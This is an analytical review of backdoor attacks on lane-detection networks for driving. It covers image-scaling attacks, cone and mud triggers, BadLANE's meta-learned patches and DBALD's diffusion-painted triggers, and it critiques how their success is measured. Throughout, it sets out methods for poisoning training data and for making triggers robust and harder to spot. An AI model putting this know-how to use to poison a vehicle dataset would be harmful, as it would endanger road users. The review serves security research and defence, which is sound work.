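The last column applies the formula of Quiring and colleagues, with their kernel widths of 4 for OpenCV's bicubic function and twice the reduction for Pillow's bilinear one. A value above 1 means the windows overlap and the function reads pixels more than once. None of the four detectors leaves gaps between the windows, so none ignores any pixels completely.

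This does not rule the attack out, because a pixel counts as read in r even if it hardly affects the result. When OpenCV's bicubic function samples a point halfway between two pixels, it gives the four nearest pixels along each axis weights of about −0.09, 0.59, 0.59 and −0.09. With PolyLaneNet's reduction of four, the middle pixels of each block therefore largely determine the result. In the invented block, an attacker would only need to lower those pixels to 87 to bring the scaled pixel down to 40, and the block's mean would stay at about 172. SCNN is also more vulnerable than its reduction of 2.5 suggests, because the sampling points fall close to particular pixels, and 4 pixels in every 25 carry about 77% of the total weight.

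LaneATT is a difficult case for this attack because its images are shrunk by a factor of exactly two. At that ratio, every pixel has a large weight in one window and a small negative weight in the next, and the two add up to the same total for every pixel, so there are no unimportant pixels to leave unchanged. Apart from effects at the edges, any sizeable patch therefore has the same average brightness before and after scaling. A patch of pale road that has to turn into the side of a dark car must already be that dark, on average, in the full-size image. An attacker could still hide some very fine texture this way, but not a whole cone or a different stretch of road. So either the full-size images for LaneATT looked largely like the left turns they were supposed to conceal, or the shrunken images matched their targets poorly.

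The closest published test supports this. Area scaling averages all the pixels in a block, so it also gives every pixel the same influence. Quiring and colleagues devised two attacks against it. Both produced the desired small image every time, but the hidden picture was visible in all the full-size images. They then made the attack easier by pairing each hidden picture with the most similar source image available and keeping the 100 best pairs. The two attacks averaged 16 and 12 decibels on a standard measure of similarity, where more than 25 indicates a strong match, and the hidden picture was still visible every time.

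Highway scenes may be a better starting point than those pairs, which came from a general collection of photographs. Two TuSimple images usually share a grey road and a pale sky, so most pixels need only a modest change. However, the lane lines, cars and cones need a large change. A person checking annotations looks at the lane lines, and a faint second set bending the other way would look suspicious.

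Quiring and colleagues showed 36 people attack images with reduction factors from 2 to 10 and asked them to name the objects they saw. With OpenCV's bilinear and bicubic functions, participants missed most of the attacks when the factor exceeded five. All four lane detectors shrink their input images by a factor of less than five.

Han and colleagues did not run a comparable study. In an appendix, they analyse a single poisoned image made for PolyLaneNet's fourfold reduction, from 1280 × 720 to 320 × 180, which is the largest in the experiment and twice LaneATT's. They report that the image's histogram resembles that of the clean original. A histogram counts how many pixels have each brightness and ignores where they are, so two different stretches of grey highway could have similar histograms. Comparing histograms therefore cannot show whether a second road is faintly visible.

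An attack would be more likely to succeed if the attacker supplied larger photographs. Quiring and colleagues point out that whoever chooses the size of the source image controls the reduction. One oversized image in a TuSimple-like set would stand out, but a vendor could deliver the whole set at 2560 × 1440, which would double every figure in the table's reduction column. LaneATT would then have the reduction that PolyLaneNet has now. Nobody seems to have tested this on a lane detector.

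### UltraFast and smoothed scaling

UltraFast's small reduction is one obstacle, and its scaling function is another. Pillow widens its bilinear window in proportion to the reduction, which smooths the image as it shrinks. Xiao and colleagues print the weights for reducing a row of four pixels to two. For the first output pixel, unsmoothed bilinear scaling would average the first two pixels equally and ignore the others, while Pillow gives the first three pixels weights of 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7. At a reduction of four, Pillow's window is eight pixels wide. If the attacker had altered every block like the invented block, Pillow would return about 160, the average a person sees from a distance, instead of 40.

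*Downscaling Attack and Defense*, a 2020 paper on the same weakness, concludes that an attack on smoothed scaling would require extensive changes to the source image. This agrees with the study by Quiring and colleagues, whose participants noticed the hidden picture in every attack image made for Pillow's bilinear or bicubic function, whatever the reduction. Quiring and colleagues also tried letting the attack change two pixels freely and the others by no more than 10 brightness levels. At reductions between four and five, this version never succeeded against the bilinear function. It succeeded against the bicubic function with one image in 120, and that image had obvious traces of the hidden picture.

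UltraFast should therefore resist the clean-annotation attack better than most detectors, but Han and colleagues report an angle of 30.3 degrees for it under L2R, well above LaneATT's 21.3. The two are compatible because smoothing does not stop an attacker from producing the desired small image. It only forces the attacker to change so much of the large image that people notice. In tests by Quiring and colleagues, 87% of the attacks on Pillow's bilinear function still caused a classifier to recognize the hidden object. The most plausible explanation is that UltraFast learned the backdoor from images that would not have passed an inspection. Another possibility is that Han's team trained it on images that were already small, in which case the result would not involve Pillow.

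Han and colleagues surveyed 21 detectors, 11 of which use a smoothed Pillow function. They treat Pillow and OpenCV as two sources of the same few functions and do not mention that "bilinear" means something different in each.

It is unclear whether anyone outside the original team has repeated the clean-annotation experiment on lane detectors. *TransCAB* (2022) proposes a clean-annotation backdoor for object detectors, which draw boxes around cars or people, and cites the work on image scaling. Success on that task would not establish how visible the poisoning is in lane images.

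The libraries' behaviour also depends on their version. Quiring and colleagues inspected OpenCV 4.1, Pillow 6.0 and TensorFlow 1.14, all from 2019. Three leading machine-learning frameworks used bilinear scaling by default, and it was unsmoothed in the two that relied on OpenCV or on TensorFlow's own code. Programs that called Pillow directly got nearest-neighbour scaling by default, the only Pillow function without smoothing. By late 2020, *Downscaling Attack and Defense* described smoothing as Pillow's default, so this setting had apparently changed. To find out whether a detector is exposed, a developer would have to check the combination of installed version, scaling function and how much the image is shrunk. Area scaling was the safer choice in all three libraries. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) still lists it as a way to prevent the attack, though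 it can blur an image and takes longer to compute.

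## 2022 to 2024: how a wrong lane is measured

Researchers measure a backdoor attack on a classifier by its success rate, the share of answers that are wrong, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit. A lane detector returns dozens of points, and a backdoor may shift all of them slightly or bend one boundary sharply and leave the others alone, so researchers have to decide what to measure. In 2022, Han and colleagues used an angle as their measure. In 2024, a different group returned to a success rate but defined it differently.

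### The rotation angle

Han and colleagues use three points in the image. S is the vehicle's position. G is its true destination, halfway between the far ends of the two annotated boundaries of its lane. T is the same midpoint for the boundaries that the detector predicts. The rotation angle α is the angle at S between the lines to G and T:

α = arccos [ (SG · ST) / (‖SG‖ × ‖ST‖) ]

SG and ST are the vectors from S to G and from S to T, the dot is their scalar product, and ‖ ‖ is a vector's length.

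In an invented example, the vehicle is at (640, 720), the middle of the bottom edge of a TuSimple image. The true end point is (640, 300) and the predicted one is (440, 300), so SG is (0, −420) and ST is (−200, −420). Their scalar product is 0 × (−200) + (−420) × (−420) = 176,400, and their lengths are 420 and about 465. Dividing the scalar product by the product of the lengths gives 0.903, the cosine of an angle of about 25 degrees. This is close to the angle the cones caused in LaneATT.

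The formula uses only the far ends of the lane, so a predicted lane that swings across the road and comes back to the correct end point scores zero. Errors to the left and right score the same because the arccosine is never negative. If a detector reports no lanes, there is no end point from which to calculate an angle.

An unpoisoned PolyLaneNet had an average angle error of 3.1 degrees on images with cones, but the comparison with unpoisoned models accounts for this.

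### Degrees in the picture and degrees on the road

Han and colleagues place the points in the input frame and describe no conversion to road coordinates, so α is almost certainly an angle in the image rather than the angle by which the car would turn.

If a camera is level and faces straight down the road, a point d pixels to the side of the image centre is arctan(d / f) off the car's heading, where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the predicted end point in the example, 200 pixels to the left, is about 11 degrees off the heading, while the rotation angle is 25 degrees. If both lanes ended at row 500 instead of row 300, the predicted point would still be 11 degrees off, but the rotation angle would rise to 42 degrees, so the score also depends on how far up the image the lanes reach.

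TuSimple (2017) has no calibration file for its lane-detection images, so nobody can convert the published angles exactly. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, had to estimate the camera's geometry by hand from the size of the lanes and their markings. The angles are still useful for comparing two models on the same images.

### Why the success rate came back

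Han and colleagues rejected success rate as a measure partly because it counted boundaries that their attack did not change. It also requires a threshold fixed in advance, and two attacks with the same rate can have very different effects. Under a 20-pixel tolerance, a boundary drawn 25 pixels from its true position and one drawn 250 pixels away both count as misses, but the second is much more likely to put a car off the road.

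In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues introduced BadLANE, an attack with a mud-like trigger, and dropped the angle as a measure for a different reason. They wanted to know whether the detector draws the lane that the attacker specified, which a larger angle does not show. If the false annotations turn the lanes by 4.5 degrees and the detector turns them by 25, the detector has not learned the specified lane, but the attack scores higher by angle than one that produces the intended 4.5 degrees.

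They define four false outputs, each of which changes every boundary in the image. The table applies them to the left edge of the car's lane in the earlier invented example. That edge lies at positions 400, 505 and 615 on rows 700, 500 and 300. The last column counts the rows where the true boundary is within 20 pixels of the false one.

| Attack | What the false annotation does | False positions | True boundary still matches |
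|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | moves every point sideways by a fixed number of pixels, here 60 to the right | 460, 565, 675 | 0 of 3 |
| Rotation | turns each boundary about its starting point, here by 4.5° to the left | 400, 486, 576 | 2 of 3 |
| Straightening | continues the first stretch of the boundary as a straight line | 400, 505, 610 | 3 of 3 |
| Disappearance | removes every point | none | – |

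If a false point falls outside the image, the attacker discards it.

Zhang and colleagues then score the detector twice with the same kind of formula. For test image i, Sᵢ is the number of points in the true annotation and Cᵢ is the number that the detector gets right, to within 20 pixels. Sᵢ* and Cᵢ* are the same counts for the false annotation:

accuracy = Σ Cᵢ / Σ Sᵢ

attack success rate (ASR) = Σ Cᵢ* / Σ Sᵢ*

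They compute accuracy on clean images and the attack success rate (ASR) on images with the trigger. Because the false annotation changes every boundary, counting every boundary is reasonable, and Han and colleagues' main objection no longer applies. But this ASR measures how closely the output follows the attacker's instructions, so it cannot be compared with the success rate Han and colleagues tried, which measured how far the output had moved from the truth in any direction.

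A dangerous failure can also get a low score. With an offset of 60 pixels, only points shifted by 40 to 80 pixels count as matches. If the trigger made the detector shift the lanes by 150 pixels, every point would be a miss, even though the car would be in more danger.

### Twenty pixels

The 20-pixel tolerance comes from TuSimple's contest, and Sato and Chen see no justification for it. They argue that a lane-centring system can cope with a larger error if the detected lines stay parallel to the real ones. They also argue that points near the car should matter more than distant ones, and the two lines beside the car more than the lines of other lanes.

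A fixed number of pixels also covers a greater distance on the road the farther ahead it is measured. Suppose that the camera with the 1,000-pixel focal length is 1.5 metres above flat ground and the horizon is at row 250. Row 700 then shows the road 3.3 metres ahead, where 20 pixels cover about 7 centimetres. Row 300 shows it 30 metres ahead, where 20 pixels cover 60 centimetres. In the offset attack, a shift of 60 pixels is 20 centimetres at row 700 and 1.8 metres at row 300, so lanes shifted sideways in the image are rotated on the road, in this case by about 3.4 degrees. The four false outputs are named for how they look in the image, and a car that followed an "offset" lane would veer.

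Sato and Chen measured drift directly by simulating a car that steers by the detector's output for one second, or 20 frames, and recording its greatest distance from the centre of the lane. They ran the simulation on 100 recorded drives with a misleading patch on the road, an attack that leaves the network unchanged. SCNN placed 68% of its points within 20 pixels of their true position and PolyLaneNet placed 59%, but the car steered by SCNN strayed further, by 0.48 metres on average against 0.38. Across the drives, accuracy correlated only weakly with drift for all four detectors, with coefficients between −0.27 and 0.08.

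Sato and Chen put more weight on the drives without a patch, where the correlations between accuracy and drift were between −0.57 and −0.65. They conclude that improving accuracy may have made driving worse. This seems backwards, since a negative correlation should mean that better detection went with less drift. The results under attack are the stronger reason not to use the share of matching points as a measure of danger.

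### A score that starts at 53%

An attack that has no effect should have an ASR near zero when the offset is 60 pixels, because the detector still draws the true lanes, which are three times the tolerance away from the false ones. Far ahead, where the boundaries are close together in the image, a shifted boundary may coincide with its neighbour, but this should add only a few matches.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also trained PolyLaneNet with two older kinds of trigger, a small white square in the bottom right corner of the image and a small picture blended into the same corner. The attack success rates (ASRs) were 52.60% and 53.00%. They then moved the triggers, changed their shape and size, and added sunlight, shadow, rain and snow, but neither score changed by as much as half a point. If PolyLaneNet had learned to respond to either trigger, these changes would surely have weakened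 the response. It had therefore almost certainly never learned them, and about 53% is the no-effect score, meaning what a model scores when the trigger changes nothing.

The other three detectors did learn the triggers, but when a change in the scene made a trigger fail completely, their scores also dropped no lower than 51% to 53%. Four networks with different designs are unlikely to share this minimum by coincidence, so it probably comes from the annotations or the scoring.

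The most likely explanation is that the scoring counts rows with no lane as correct. As printed, Zhang and colleagues' formula divides by the number of lane points. According to Sato and Chen, TuSimple's own accuracy metric instead pairs each true lane with its best-fitting prediction and divides the number of matches by the number of sampled rows. A lane boundary rarely covers all of these rows. If a row is empty in both the annotation and the detector's output, and the scoring counts this as agreement, that row is a match regardless of the trigger's effect.

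Suppose an image has 48 sampled rows and a boundary covers 23 of them. The false annotation moves those 23 points by 60 pixels and leaves the other 25 rows empty. A detector that ignores the trigger misses all 23 points but matches the annotation on the 25 empty rows, so it scores 25/48, or 52%. (With the 56 rows listed earlier for TuSimple, about 30 empty rows would give about the same score.) This is close to the published floor, but neither paper states how the scoring treats an empty row, so this explanation is an inference.

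If this is right, the clean accuracies are inflated too. PolyLaneNet's accuracy of about 89% would include 53 percentage points that it gets without finding any real lane points, so it would have found (89 − 53) / (100 − 53), or roughly 77%, of the real lane points.

### Other floors for other attacks

The score an attack would get if it had no effect depends on how much the false lane overlaps with the true one. For straightening, the overlap is almost complete, because most TuSimple lanes are already nearly straight. Averaged over the changes in the scene, all four attacks on LaneATT scored between 93.16% and 93.32%, including those that mostly failed under the same changes when the task was an offset. Zhang and colleagues selected images with curved lanes for poisoning, but the attacks still scored about the same. They suggest that straightening is easier, and mention overlap as a possible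 reason. The overlap alone could account for these scores, so they provide almost no evidence that the backdoor straightens lanes.

Rotation by 4.5 degrees lies in between because the false boundary starts at the same point as the true one and gradually diverges from it. On PolyLaneNet, the two corner triggers scored 60% and 61%. BadLANE scored 67%, only six or seven percentage points above the corner triggers, which probably had no effect.

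Failed attacks score lowest on disappearance, where the corner triggers scored 9.21% and 5.25% on PolyLaneNet. Low scores are what one would expect from a failed attack, but these do not fit the explanation for the 53%. If empty rows counted as matches, a detector that still draws every lane would score about half here too, because it also leaves the usual rows empty. The printed formula cannot have produced these scores either, because it becomes zero divided by zero when an annotation has no points. Zhang and colleagues must have scored disappearance by some other rule, which they do not give, so an average over all four attacks would mix different scales.

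### Rescaling the score

A simple correction, which does not come from any of these papers, makes the offset scores easier to read:

rescaled score = (ASR − no-effect score) / (clean accuracy − no-effect score)

Clean accuracy is the upper limit because a detector that misplaces some points on ordinary roads will presumably misplace about as many when it draws the false lanes. If the backdoor works fully in a share q of the images and not at all in the rest, the ASR is q × (clean accuracy) + (1 − q) × (no-effect score), and the rescaled score equals q.

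For an offset of 60 pixels, with a no-effect score of 53% and a clean accuracy of 95%, the conversion is:

| Published ASR | Rescaled score |
|---|---|
| 53% | 0% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 74% | 50% |
| 90% | 88% |
| 95% | 100% |

Rescaling makes failed attacks look much worse but barely changes the results of successful ones. It also widens the differences between scores, because one published point equals about 2.4 rescaled points.

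The no-effect score is an estimate from failed triggers. A proper control would be to run an unpoisoned detector on the images with triggers and compare its output with the false annotations. An error of one point in the estimate matters little for the offset attack, but for straightening on LaneATT, the no-effect score is only about two points from the clean accuracy, so the rescaled score would be mostly noise.

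The upper limit for disappearance should be 100%, because a detector does not need to locate lanes accurately to report none. BadLANE scored 93.24% for disappearance on PolyLaneNet, above the backdoored model's accuracy of roughly 89% on clean images in the offset trials.

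## 2024: moved cones, changed light and a mud trigger

Han and colleagues tested their backdoor on images in which the cones looked much as they had in training. On the road, the same two cones change position in every frame as the car approaches. With the example camera used earlier, cones two metres to the left appear 111 pixels left of centre at 18 metres and 200 pixels left at ten metres. They also drop from row 333 to row 400 and cover about three times as many pixels. At 45 miles per hour, the car travels those eight metres in 0.4 seconds.

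Zhang and colleagues measured what such changes do to the cone attack, then designed BadLANE to survive them.

### The cones, retested

For the retest, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images, or about 363 in TuSimple, where Han's team had used at most 100. The cones covered 900 pixels, a thousandth of the picture, and always stood in the same place on the middle-left lane. With the example camera, two cones 70 centimetres high and 40 wide would cover 900 pixels at about 18 metres. The team tested four detectors with the trigger unchanged and under eight changes. Four changes varied the trigger's position, shape, size and viewpoint, and the other four simulated sunlight, shadow, rain and snow.

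The table gives five of the nine scores for LaneATT with a false annotation that shifts every lane by 60 pixels. The last column rescales each attack success rate (ASR) as before, using a no-effect score of 53% and a clean accuracy of 95%.

| Test images | ASR | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Cones as in training | 94.18% | 98% |
| Cones at another size | 92.73% | 95% |
| Cones from another viewpoint | 64.10% | 26% |
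| Cones moved | 55.30% | 5% |
| Cones in simulated sunlight | 51.36% | below 0% |

Moving the cones almost disabled the backdoor. After rescaling, the result for moved cones is (55.30 − 53) / (95 − 53), or about 5%, compared with 98% for the cones in their trained position. The published figure of 55.30% makes the attack look as if it still works more than half the time.

The score in sunlight is slightly below the no-effect score, which is only an estimate and may vary with the images. Glare could also have lowered the score by making it hard for LaneATT to find any lanes, in which case the result would be weak evidence about the trigger. BadLANE's results make this unlikely. BadLANE averaged 93.07% on LaneATT under changed weather and light. If this is the mean of the four simulated conditions, and none of them scored above 95%, its score in sunlight was at least 87%. LaneATT could still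 place lanes accurately in those images, so it had more likely stopped responding to the cones.

The cones' size mattered much less than their position. A larger or smaller pair in the same place still covers many of the same pixels, which may be why it triggered the backdoor in LaneATT. This helps the attacker somewhat, but as a car approaches real cones, their size and position in the image change together.

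### Was the retest fair?

Han and colleagues wanted the backdoor to ignore cones in the wrong place but published no test of this. The retest provides one for position. When the cones are moved, LaneATT behaves almost as if they were not there. Zhang's team presents this as a weakness, though it is partly what Han and colleagues intended.

The retest may also have made the attack more sensitive to the cones' position than it was in 2022. In the original method, the cones stood beside a chosen lane boundary, so their place in the picture would have varied at least slightly between images. A network trained on those images might tolerate a small shift better than one trained with the cones always in the same place.

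The cone trigger works about as well as the mud trigger when the scene is unaltered. Liao and colleagues later compared the two attacks on LaneATT, using TuSimple images and the same 60-pixel offset, and report an attack success rate of 90.27% for the cone attack and 89.76% for BadLANE. They were proposing a third attack and had no obvious reason to favour either of the others. The case for the mud trigger therefore depends on how the two attacks perform when the scene changes.

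### Why a fixed position fails

If the cones are in the same place in every poisoned image, the rule "cones at this spot" separates poisoned images from clean ones as well as "cones anywhere" does. The training data doesn't favour the more general rule, because it contains no images of displaced cones with a false annotation.

LaneATT's design probably encourages the narrow rule. Its early layers apply the same filters across the whole image, so they can detect a cone anywhere. The later layers are less flexible because, for each candidate line, they use a separate set of weights for each height in the image. If the cones always appear at one height, only the weights for that height learn to respond to them. Moving the cones sideways also puts them on different candidate lines, which the attention mechanism has learned to combine differently. This explanation fits the scores, but confirming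 it would require studying the poisoned network's internal responses.

The failure was predictable from work on image classifiers. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) examined static triggers, which have the same appearance and location in the training and test images. They found that such a backdoor is vulnerable when the test trigger differs from the training trigger, and explored this as a defence. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) reports that even a slight change in the trigger's location or appearance can sharply reduce an attack's success.

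The second of those papers also proposes a remedy: transforming the trigger during training so that it appears in several places and forms. This can be added to any backdoor attack, including one with cones. An attacker who had placed the cones at 50 different spots might have avoided much of the loss in the retest. The comparison between fixed cones and randomly placed mud therefore cannot separate the improvement due to the mud from the improvement due to varied positions.

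### A trigger without a shape

BadLANE's trigger is a patch of brown pixels with no fixed outline. Liao and colleagues, who adopt its definition for their own attack, write it as

T = { q[(w, h), c] | (w, h) ∈ R, c ∈ C }

Here q is a pixel at column w and row h with colour c. R is the region where the pixels may lie, and C is the set of permitted colours. The definition does not specify an arrangement, so any collection of brown pixels inside the region qualifies. A definition of the cone trigger would also have to specify the arrangement of its pixels.

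When Liao's team rebuilt BadLANE for comparison, they coloured 900 pixels in a 100 × 100 region, or 9% of it. If the pixels are chosen independently, two such patches in the same region share about 81 positions, whereas two copies of the fixed cones would share all 900. Zhang and colleagues also place the patches at random, so the region moves from image to image.

This removes the network's shortcut, because memorising the pattern in one poisoned image would reduce its error on that image but not on the next. All the poisoned images share the colour and the approximate amount of it, so a network that responds to those features can fit the false annotations in every image. Whether the patch is seen from the left or the right then matters little, because the trigger has no fixed outline to distort.

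Zhang and colleagues intend the trigger to cover both mud on the road and dirt on the camera lens. Dirt on the lens could be more harmful because it stays in the same place in the image and could keep the backdoor active frame after frame. A patch of mud on the road looks larger as the car approaches, then passes out of view.

But scattered pixels only roughly imitate mud. LaneATT halves the image in each direction, so each pixel it receives comes largely from a block of four in the original. With 9% of the original pixels coloured brown at random, about 31% of those blocks would contain any brown, and most of these would contain just one brown pixel. The network therefore receives something closer to faint brown speckle than to solid mud. A backdoor trained on speckle might respond even more strongly to solid mud, or it might fail to recognise it. Edited images cannot settle this, so the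 team had good reason to run an additional trial on a small robot.

### Putting the weather into the patch

Light and weather also change the colour of mud. Suppose mud in ordinary daylight has red, green and blue values of 120, 80 and 50. In shade at 40% of that brightness, it would be (48, 32, 20), almost black. Glare that added 80 to each value would make it (200, 160, 130), a pale beige close to the colour of some concrete. A network trained only on mud of the first colour might not recognise it in the other two.

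The attacker could try to solve this by simulating rain, snow and sunlight across the whole of each poisoned image. But then rain would appear mainly alongside false annotations, and the network might learn to treat rain as the trigger. If so, it would draw the lanes wrongly whenever it rained, and the developer would soon notice. The attacker could add rain to clean images too, but would have to alter far more of the dataset.

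BadLANE varies the patch instead. Zhang and colleagues use meta-learning to train a generator, a network that produces patches of pixels. Meta-learning is a way to search for network settings that work across a group of related tasks or need only a small adjustment for each one. In BadLANE, the tasks correspond to different conditions of weather and light.

In a common form of meta-learning, the program makes a trial adjustment to the generator for one task, such as snow, and measures the loss on further snow images. It does the same for rain, shadow and sunlight, then changes the generator's original settings to reduce the combined loss. A generator that produced good patches for sunlight but poor ones for snow would still have a high combined loss, so training has to find settings that work in all the conditions.

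The resulting patches, called meta-triggers, contain traces of different environments. The attacker uses them as the starting point for the brown pixels in the poisoned images. The customer then trains the lane detector in the normal way, and neither the customer nor the car runs the generator. To activate the backdoor in any weather, the attacker needs only something that looks enough like the patches.

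### What each part contributes

Zhang and colleagues tested the design by removing parts of it (an ablation). The table shows two of the comparisons for LaneATT, with the rescaled scores in brackets.

| What changed in the test images | Part removed from BadLANE | Reduced version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and light | meta-learning | 83.12% (72%) | 93.07% (95%) |
| Driving perspective | meta-learning and shapeless patch | 71.25% (43%) | 92.54% (94%) |

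Meta-learning clearly helps, but the backdoor keeps most of its strength without it. A shapeless patch alone still has a rescaled score of 72% when the weather changes, while the fixed cones stopped working in sunlight. Much of BadLANE's resistance to changes in light therefore seems to come from the shapeless patch, the simpler half of its design. Training on many different patches may make the network less sensitive to all their properties, including colour, or the cones may have been unusually sensitive to light. Orange cones and brown mud differ in too many ways for these scores to distinguish the two explanations.

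The perspective comparison removes the shapeless patch and the generator together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes to the gain from 43% to 94%. The patch may account for most of it, since the generator was designed for weather, but the generator also makes the patches more varied, which could help with perspective too.

For 10% poisoning, the paper gives an overall score of 92.78%. This matches the mean of the two full-version scores in the table if 93.07% counts for four conditions and 92.54% for five. There were four changes of weather and light and four of perspective, so the fifth condition is presumably the test with an unchanged trigger. If so, including that easier test raises the reduced version's perspective average of 71.25%. If the reduced version scored 94% on it, about the same as the cones, its average over the four real changes of perspective would be (5 × 71.25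 − 94) / 4, or about 66%, which rescales to 30%. The complete design would then look more valuable than the table suggests.

### More images for a looser trigger

The team also varied the poisoning rate. The counts below are for TuSimple's 3,626 training images, and the last column is the chance that a developer inspecting 100 of them at random would open at least one poisoned image.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | ASR on LaneATT | Rescaled | Chance of opening one |
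|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36 | 74.13% | 50% | 63% |
| 5% | 181 | 92.22% | 93% | over 99% |
| 10% | 363 | 92.78% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Almost all the gain comes from raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 5%. Doubling it to 10% adds only about half a point, so an attacker would have little reason to do so. BadLANE therefore didn't need the 10% rate used in the main experiments.

At 1%, the backdoor is half effective on average. The average doesn't show whether it works in about half the images under every condition, or works well under some conditions and fails under others. The difference matters for road safety because a backdoor that works reliably in good weather but fails in snow is more dangerous on a sunny day than the average suggests.

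The cone attack seemed to need fewer poisoned images, since 20 were enough for most of its effect on LaneATT. The comparison is loose because the two sets of results use different measures and the cones did not have to work in simulated snow. The difference is plausible, though, because a network can learn to recognise one object from 20 similar examples but must train on many shapes to learn that shape is irrelevant. A more robust trigger therefore requires more poisoned images, which increases the attacker's risk of discovery.

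### Ordinary dirt

A trigger that works in almost any form may also be set off by accident. With the example camera, a flat patch of mud covering 0.6 square metres takes up about 110 pixels at 20 metres, 900 at ten metres and 7,200 at five. Any patch between 0.1 and 5 square metres will cover 900 pixels at some distance between roughly five and 20 metres from the car. Such patches are common on roads near farm tracks and building sites. Wet leaves or a rust-coloured stain might also be brown enough, depending on the range of colours the network has learned.

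Good accuracy on clean test images is little evidence that a network has no backdoor. When Liao and colleagues searched the clean data for objects that resembled their triggers, they found cone-like shapes in only 129 images and no mud-like textures. A poisoned network could misdetect the lanes at every muddy patch and still do well on a test set without mud. The training data also lacks muddy roads with correct annotations, so the network has no examples from which to learn the difference between the attacker's patches and ordinary dirt.

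Running a poisoned and an unpoisoned detector on photographs of naturally muddy roads would directly test how often real mud activates the backdoor by accident. Lane shifts that appeared only in the poisoned detector's output would count as accidental activations. Liao's team accepts that any backdoor attack will produce false activations once a system is in open use. That seems right, but their frequency would vary a great deal between attacks, and a shapeless brown trigger would probably cause them more often than most.

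Frequent accidental activations could expose the backdoor to the attacker's disadvantage, and they endanger everyone else on the road even when no attacker is present. BadLANE gives up the protection against accidental activation that a rare arrangement of objects provides, in exchange for a trigger that still works from a moving car. It is hard to see how a trigger could fully have both properties. Training on correctly annotated images of ordinary mud might make the network more selective, but the attacker would have to meet another condition on the road for each distinction the network learned.

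### Patches that a person can see

The poisoned images are also easier to spot than the word "mud" suggests. Zhang and colleagues admit that the meta-triggers contain obvious patterns. Liao and colleagues call BadLANE visually conspicuous, and they tested this with software that detects generated or edited images. One detector flagged 35.60% of BadLANE's poisoned images on TuSimple and 59.31% on CULane, compared with 1.31% and 6.27% for the cone attack. Liao's team had an interest in showing that older triggers were visible, but the gap between mud and cones does not depend on how their own attack performed.

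The software was over 90% accurate on clean images, so it may wrongly flag up to one in ten of them. In a TuSimple training set with 181 poisoned images, it would flag about 64 of those and as many as 345 clean ones. A developer would need an afternoon at most to check these roughly 400 images, and a single confirmed case would be enough to cast doubt on the supplier.

The annotations would then reveal the attack even if the patches did not. As in the poison-annotation attack, anyone who draws the annotations on the images can see the false lanes, and a 60-pixel offset puts every marked line beside the paint it should follow.

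## 2025 and 2026: generated cones and mud on city roads

BadLANE's brown pixels still work when the weather changes, but they look pasted on. In 2025, Liao and colleagues proposed DBALD, which they presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. DBALD uses an image generator to add a small cone or a splash of mud to each training photograph, with light and texture that match the surrounding road. It also calculates where to put the trigger, whereas the cone attack used a fixed place and BadLANE a random one.

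DBALD is another poison-annotation attack, and its false annotations are much the same as before. They shift the lanes by 60 pixels, rotate them by 9 degrees (twice BadLANE's angle) or remove them.

### Choosing the place

SAM2, a model that divides an image into objects and surfaces, first marks out the road. A window slides across the marked area and yields roughly 100 to 400 candidate positions. The attacker then passes the image through an unpoisoned detector and calculates how strongly each pixel affects the detector's loss:

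M(i, j) = Σₖ |∂L / ∂xᵢⱼₖ|

Here L is the loss and xᵢⱼₖ is the brightness of the pixel at (i, j) in colour channel k. The derivative is how fast the loss changes with that brightness. In an invented example, a pixel with derivatives of 0.02 for red, −0.05 for green and 0.01 for blue scores 0.08. The absolute values stop the colours from cancelling out. The trigger goes into the candidate window with the strongest response.

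Lane detectors are trained with one loss for whether a lane exists and another for where it lies. DBALD uses the existence loss when the attacker wants to remove lanes and the position loss when the attacker wants to shift or turn them. In LaneATT, the existence loss is a focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the network classifies poorly, and the position loss adds up the distances between predicted and true points. The two losses produce noticeably different maps, so mud meant to erase the lanes can end up in a different spot from mud meant to move them.

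For the two segmentation models, RESA and SCNN, Liao and colleagues list cross-entropy as the loss for removing lanes and binary cross-entropy as the loss for moving them. This matches their description of RESA but is reversed for SCNN, which uses cross-entropy to classify pixels and binary cross-entropy to decide whether a lane exists. Either the list simplifies what they did, or they chose SCNN's trigger positions with the wrong loss.

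It is not obvious that this should work, because the map describes how a detector without a backdoor responds to tiny changes, and a cone is a large change. Liao and colleagues argue that a network memorises a trigger more easily in a place that already strongly influences its output. As evidence, they report that after 100 passes through the training data, 47.39% of the poisoned network's sensitivity fell on the trigger region when they had chosen the position, 44.13% when they had placed the trigger at random, and 41.58% when the image was clean. But the trigger window measures 40 × 40 pixels, less than 0.2% of a CULane image. On a clean image, 42% of the sensitivity is unlikely to fall in so small an area, so the "region" must be much larger than the trigger, and the percentages are weak evidence about the trigger itself.

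A direct comparison on CULane is more convincing. Choosing the mud's position instead of placing it at random raised the attack success rate (ASR) on LaneATT by 5.7 percentage points for the offset attack, 3.3 for rotation and 0.7 for disappearance. On RESA, the gains were 7.5, 6.9 and 3.9 points. For disappearance, ASR means the share of lanes that vanish.

### Painting the trigger

A diffusion model creates an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. Liao and colleagues used an existing image editor of this kind, UltraEdit, with prompts such as "Add a small traffic cone" and a mask that marks the 40 × 40 window. On every second step, the program changes only the part inside the mask and keeps the original scene outside it. On the steps in between it processes the whole image, which helps the new object blend in. (The printed formula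 puts random noise outside the mask, but the explanation refers to the original image, and only that would preserve the scene.)

The whole-image steps can damage whatever is next to the mask. Liao and colleagues show examples with bent lane markings and an incomplete vehicle. They therefore add two losses that steer the generator while it removes the noise:

L_lane = MSE(generated image, clean image), over the lane markings

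L_env = SSIM(generated image, clean image), over the surroundings

MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels of two images. SSIM, or structural similarity, compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and is higher when the images are more alike. Minimising SSIM, as the printed formula does, would make the surroundings less like the original, so the program presumably minimises 1 − SSIM.

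Leaving out either loss made the images easier for forensic software to flag. The lane loss probably also helps the backdoor. If the generator bent the paint in every poisoned image, the network could learn to treat bent paint as the trigger, and a real cone beside a straight line might have no effect.

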